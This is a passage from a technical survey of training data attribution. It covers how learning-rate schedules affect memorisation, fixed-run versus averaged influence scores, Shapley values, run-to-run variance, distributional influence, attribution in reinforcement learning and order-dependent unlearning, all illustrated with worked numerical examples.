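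The near-equality depends on the learning-rate schedule, just as equal weighting depended on a rate of 1/t in the earlier example of estimating a mean. A falling learning rate might similarly have made the exact matches in Pythia's finished model more evenly spread. Lesci and colleagues measured what remained at step 95,000, when a cosine schedule ending between zero and a tenth of the peak rate would still have been at 25% to 33% of the peak. The model had therefore trained on the latest blocks at a fairly high rate, and their effects had had little time to fade. Biderman and colleagues tested the model at step 143,000, when the rate was much lower.

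### Separating the learning rate from the model's maturity

A memorisation profile separates the initial size of a training example's effect from how much of it remains later. It cannot identify the cause of either, because the learning rate, the model's maturity and the number of remaining updates all change together during a single run. Banaei and colleagues' results have the same limitation, since all their insertions used one schedule.

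Separating these causes requires runs with different learning-rate schedules. Chang and colleagues included invented facts in training runs with a constant learning rate, and their results favour the learning rate as the explanation, at least after the first 170 billion tokens.

Bergsma and colleagues measured the loss of finished models on their own training batches. In one run, the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell. The finished model had lower loss on batches from the high-rate periods, especially those late in training, while its loss on batches seen at a rate near zero returned to its highest level. Neighbouring periods differ little in the model's maturity or in how much training follows, so the learning rate probably explains the difference. In other runs, they changed the learning rate, weight decay or batch size. The curves of loss against when each batch was seen had nearly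 the same shape whenever the timescale of AdamW's moving average covered the same fraction of training. With a longer timescale, the best-remembered batches came earlier in training.

How much the model has already learned may still matter near the start. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models absorb new text best about 10–20% of the way through training. One possible reason is that earlier in training, a model has learned too little about language to store exact sequences. If so, a high learning rate in the first few thousand steps would not be enough to make the model memorise text from those steps.

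### Averages and individual documents

Difference-in-differences estimates an average for a group of texts and cannot show what one exposure did to one document. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.031, larger than their mean of 0.022. Using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score identified 8.8%.

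Some of this variation comes from the other insertions. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and arXiv papers that neither run had trained on gained an average of 0.042 per token, more than the additional 0.023 that an arXiv paper gained from its own insertion. Stack Exchange posts that neither run had trained on gained 0.007, so using them as the comparison group for arXiv papers would have made the effect of an exposure look more than twice as large as it was.

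## Whether an example has a single influence score

The OLMo 2 experiment measured an average effect precisely, but the effect on any one document was uncertain. Similarly, the effect of a single document changes from one training run to the next, so anyone who wants one score for it has to decide which runs the score should describe.

| Score | Question it answers | Role of timing |
|---|---|---|
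| One exposure in one fixed run | What did this use of the text do to this model? | Timing is part of the score |
| Average over initialisations and data orders | What would the text typically do in a new run? | Averaged away, unless the text keeps a fixed position |
| Comparison of whole distributions of runs | How would the text change the range of models that training can produce? | Same as for the average |
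| A family of similar texts | What would a model lack without any data of this kind? | Depends on where the family is placed |

### One run or the average of many

Wang and colleagues defend scoring a single exposure to a text in a fixed run because that score reflects when the model saw the text and how later documents changed its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom also favour fixed runs, partly because perfect fixed-run scores can be averaged into a score for new runs, but can't be recovered from that average.

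That argument assumes perfect predictions, but exact derivatives have so far predicted the effects of deleting examples well in only some runs. Averaging MAGIC's scores over 50 runs would also take as much computation, for each test item, as training 150 to 250 models.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, object that the fixed-run view leaves the comparison ambiguous, because training without the example could produce many different models even if the model under study is fixed. Reusing the original initialisation and batches resolves the ambiguity by choosing the alternative that differs least from the original run. This is a sensible convention for explaining one model, but it gives no reason to expect the same effect in another run.

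The choice matters if the scores are used to pay data providers, as Wang and colleagues suggest for theirs. If two people supply the same text, their fixed-run scores can differ because the shuffle put the copies at different points in training, while an average over random orders would be the same for both.

### Shapley values average over subsets

Shapley values also treat identical examples equally, but they average over subsets of the dataset. If examples join a dataset one at a time in random order, and a model is trained on each resulting subset, an example's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins. The order of joining determines only which subsets to compare, not the order of updates within each training run. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) accordingly group Data Shapley, which applies this idea to training data, with methods that compare models trained on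 different subsets.

Averaging influence over training orders can give a different score from the Shapley value, as when the training set is two copies of example A. In the one-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.5, a test item with the same loss as A has a loss of 0.5 before training, 0.125 after one copy and 0.031 after both. Removing either copy raises the final loss from 0.031 to 0.125, and swapping them changes nothing, so each has an average influence of 0.094. The Shapley value also counts the case in which the other copy is absent, where A lowers the loss by 0.375, so it is the average of 0.094 and 0.375, or 0.234.

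The two Shapley values add up to 0.469, the whole reduction in loss, whereas the two removal scores add up to only 0.188. Shapley values are therefore suited to dividing a fixed payment among contributors. They would overstate the effect of deleting one copy, because the remaining copy would still produce most of the reduction.

### How much runs vary

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the effects of single examples stand out from the randomness of training. They used two small training sets, one of 150 MNIST images covering three digits and the other of 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each version of a dataset, with or without a given example, they trained a small convolutional network ten times and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. The ten runs differed either in initialisation or in batch order.

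They then calculated a p-value for the example's effect on each test image. A small p-value means randomness alone would rarely produce such a large difference. If no example had any effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5. The table gives the averages over all pairs of training and test images.

| Dataset | Different initialisations | Different batch orders |
|---|---|---|
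| MNIST, three digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

On CIFAR-10, randomness hid most of the effects. On MNIST, most effects were clear when only the batch order varied, but all those runs shared one initialisation, so the effects could be specific to it. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a consistent effect across runs, but these were rare, and the researchers recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs. Removing one example from a much larger dataset would usually have a smaller effect, which would be even harder to detect.

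A score can be much more consistent across runs than the effect it is supposed to estimate. One method scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the test item's gradient. On MNIST with different initialisations, these scores had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the actual effects of removal. A consistent score is therefore not evidence that removing the example would have the same effect in every run.

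Part of the noise arises because Nguyen and colleagues compared every model trained with the example to every model trained without it, so the differences include variation between runs that has nothing to do with the example. Matching the runs, so that each pair shares an initialisation and data order, can remove much of this variation. Suppose the test loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and removing the example raises it by 0.001. Detecting this at two standard errors would take 20,000 unmatched runs with the example and 20,000 without. It would take 100 matched pairs if the difference within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.005.

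Li and colleagues used matched runs to test LoRIF, a compressed version of the classical influence function. They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences for three epochs, then repeated the training 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen sequence. Doing this with 50 random seeds took 2,550 runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences would have taken 51,250.

Li and colleagues averaged the scores and the measured effects over the 50 seeds. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over 487 test passages, was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method. They do not report how much an example's effect varied between seeds, so the experiment does not show how well the average describes a single run.

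### When a small change sends a run elsewhere

Matching runs reduces noise only if the two runs in a pair stay similar. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded rapidly as training continued. They measured the distance between the two networks' parameters, the similarity of their internal activations, and the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of parameters. A high barrier suggests that the runs reached different minima. Some of the differences could be superficial, because a network's hidden units can swap places without changing what it computes, so Kwok and colleagues also compared the networks after matching their units.

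Deleting an early exposure is a small change of this kind. Its measured effect on the finished model could be correct and repeatable for that run but have little to do with what the text says, because another tiny change at the same step might have moved the model just as far. Kwok and colleagues did not measure the loss on a chosen test item, so their results do not establish how often this happens to influence scores. An experimenter could find out by deleting several unrelated examples at the same step, one per run, and checking whether deleting the text in question has an unusually large effect or moves the model in an unusual direction.

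This possibility weakens the case for using a fixed-run score to judge the content of an early document. The score is still correct about what would have happened in that run, but a developer who wants to know whether the content was responsible also needs to know whether the effect recurs in other runs.

### Effects that the average hides

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the definition of influence should include the randomness of training. Training on a dataset can produce a distribution of models, and removing an example changes that distribution. They define distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of some measurement, such as test loss, with and without the example. The distributions can differ in mean, variance or overall shape.

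They compare the overall shapes of the distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a single measurement and equal numbers of runs, we can sort both sets of results, pair them in order, and take the root mean square of the differences. Suppose four runs with an example give test losses of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and four runs without it give 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Both sets have a mean of 1.0, so the average influence is zero. But the variance is 0.005 with the example and 0.145 without it, and the Wasserstein distance is about 0.32.

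Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other. The point with the largest influence by Wasserstein distance was a different one, whose removal shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also used their method to find MNIST images whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed this.

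To avoid retraining for every candidate example, the method trains a set of models on all the data, differentiates through each run to estimate the model that would have resulted without the example, and compares the two sets of models. On a standard regression dataset, the distribution it predicted for models trained on a subset was closer to the results of actual retraining than the distribution for models trained on all the data was.

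A developer who needs retraining to give repeatable results would want this information, and no average can provide it. But comparing distributions discards how each individual run changed. If two runs have test losses of 1 and 2 with an example, and 2 and 1 without it, the distributions are identical, even though removing the example changed each run's loss by 1. Wasserstein distance also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an example helped.

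### Scores for families of data

Grouping similar examples can make their influence easier to measure. If a thousand documents each lower the test loss by 0.0001 and their effects add up, removing all of them raises the loss by 0.1. That is twice the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.05 assumed above, while the effect of one document would be too small to detect. Scores for groups can also be more stable. In *MathaMAGICal*, the rankings of individual blocks hardly carried over between runs, but some patterns by type of data did.

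The score for a family is not generally the sum of its members' scores. If many documents teach the same thing, each has a low removal score, but deleting them all could remove an ability completely.

The result also depends on which examples the experimenter groups into a family. Deleting one publisher's articles may have almost no effect if other websites copied them, while deleting the articles and the copies together may have a large one. A family spread throughout training can also have a different effect from the same family placed at the end, so experimenters should report a family's score with both its contents and its placement.

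### When the model shapes its own data

All these definitions assume that later training data stay the same when an exposure is removed. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own actions and the rewards they receive, so changing the model also changes the data it gathers next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways of removing an exposure from such a run. In replay, the altered model trains on the data that the original model gathered. In what Rege calls conditional intervention, everything up to and including the exposure stays the same, but the altered model gathers its own data afterwards.

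To compare them, Rege gives the update from one exposure slightly more weight and measures how fast the expected final performance changes. Let c stand for one possible sequence of later data. Then

**influence with new data = average replay influence + Σ (change in the probability of c) × (final performance after c)**

where the sum covers every possible sequence. The first term contains the effects that earlier sections derived, such as fading and changes in later gradients. The second is positive if the exposure makes sequences that lead to good performance more likely. When the data do not depend on the model, as in ordinary pretraining, the second term is zero.

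Rege proves that replay information cannot determine the second term in general, even if an investigator knows how likely every sequence was in the original run and how the altered model would respond to each one. A two-round example from the paper shows why. The first update leaves the model with a parameter θ, which is 0 in the original run and ε if the update gets extra weight ε. The second round gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/(1+e^(−γθ)) and 0 otherwise, where γ sets how strongly the environment reacts to the model. This second reward is the final performance.

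In the original run, θ is 0 and the reward is a fair coin flip, whatever the value of γ. Environments with γ = 0 and γ = 4 therefore produce indistinguishable training logs. Replay holds the reward fixed, so changing the first update doesn't affect final performance, and the replay influence is always zero. When the altered model receives a new reward, the true influence is γ/4, which is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

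The two methods can even give opposite answers about whether an exposure helped. In another of Rege's examples, a learner chooses between two options in each of two rounds, and option 1 always gives a reward. In the first round, the learner tries option 1 and is rewarded, which raises its probability of choosing option 1 from 1/4 to 1/2. If option 0 gives a reward 95% of the time and the learning rate in the second round is 2, Rege's formulas put the first round's influence on the final probability of choosing option 1 at about −0.012 under replay and +0.246 with new data.

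The replay influence is negative because the size of the second update depends on how likely the chosen option was. If the learner already favours option 1, another reward for it produces a smaller update, and a reward for option 0 produces a larger update away from option 1. But favouring option 1 also makes the learner more likely to choose it in the second round, a much larger effect that replay leaves out. The probability of choosing option 1 in the second round is 0.98 after a rewarded choice of option 1 and 0.02 after a rewarded choice of option 0.

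An investigator can sometimes calculate the full influence from logged data. Rege shows this for cases where the learner affects later data only through its actions and the probabilities of those actions are known. The calculation reweights each logged sequence by how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been than the original learner to take the same actions. It works only if the original learner could have produced every sequence that the altered one could, and if the investigator can calculate the final performance from the original data.

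Replay is also a reasonable approximation when updates are small. For a two-option learner whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Rege proves that the gap between the two influences is at most proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, while the influence itself is generally proportional to η. As a compromise, an investigator can let the altered model gather new data for a limited number of rounds and then draw later data as if the model had not changed. The error is the sum of the effects from the rounds left out, which the investigator can bound if they know the environment's sensitivity.

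### Unlearning depends on the order of training

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A common aim is retrain equivalence, meaning the result should behave like a model trained without that data. For a model trained in several stages, this aim is incomplete unless it specifies the order of the remaining stages.

Three examples can show the problem. In the one-parameter model, training starts at θ = 0, and each update moves θ halfway to an example's target. Example F, which the developer wants to remove, has a target of 3, and examples P and Q have targets of 0 and 1.

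| Original order | Path of θ | Final θ | Final θ after retraining without F |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, P, Q | 0 → 1.5 → 0.75 → 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Q, F, P | 0 → 0.5 → 1.75 → 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

Both runs use the same examples and end with the same model, but retraining without F, with the other examples in their original order, gives different results. A method that uses only the finished model and the data therefore cannot be right for both runs. With the training history, the formula for a single exposure gives F an effect of 0.375 in the first run and 0.625 in the second, and subtracting these from 0.875 gives the correct results.

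The problem disappears if the developer only has to produce some model that training without F could have produced. Either 0.5 or 0.25 would then be acceptable for both runs. This weaker standard may be enough for a request to delete personal data, where the aim is to remove any dependence on F. It would not be enough for an investigation into how F changed a particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest unlearning as a possible use for accurate fixed-run attribution, which uses the training history that the stricter standard requires.

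### One example with opposite signs

The original examples A and B, with targets of 1 and 0, show how an example can help by one definition of influence and harm by another. Training again starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and the test loss is ½(θ−0.175)². This loss is lowest at θ = 0.175, slightly above B's target and far below A's.

| Training order | Final θ with A | Test loss with A | Test loss without A | Influence of A |
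|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.25 | 0.0028 | 0.0153 | +0.0125 |
| B then A | 0.5 | 0.0528 | 0.0153 | −0.0375 |
| Average of the two orders | | 0.0278 | 0.0153 | −0.0125 |

When A comes first, B's update halves A's effect and leaves θ close to the best value. When A comes last, θ ends much too high. A's influence is +0.0125 in the run "A then B", but −0.0125 on average over both orders.

An auditor investigating a model trained on "A then B" needs the fixed-run score, because A helped that model and the average would wrongly make A look harmful. To learn whether A's content was the reason, the auditor could repeat training with A in the same position, which would help separate A's effect from an accident of one run.

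A data buyer who will train a new model in random order needs the average influence, and A's average is a reason not to buy it. Buyers usually pay for whole collections, so they need the average effect of adding the collection to the data they already have. A buyer who retrains regularly may also want to know how the collection changes the variation between runs.

A curriculum designer can choose the order, so they need the influence of A at each available position rather than its average over all orders. The influence at each position should still be averaged over initialisations and over the order of the other data. In this example, that means using A first, where it lowers the test loss by 0.0125, and leaving it out if the only free position is at the end. If the purchase includes control over the training order, the data buyer should do the same calculation and would then have a reason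 to buy A.
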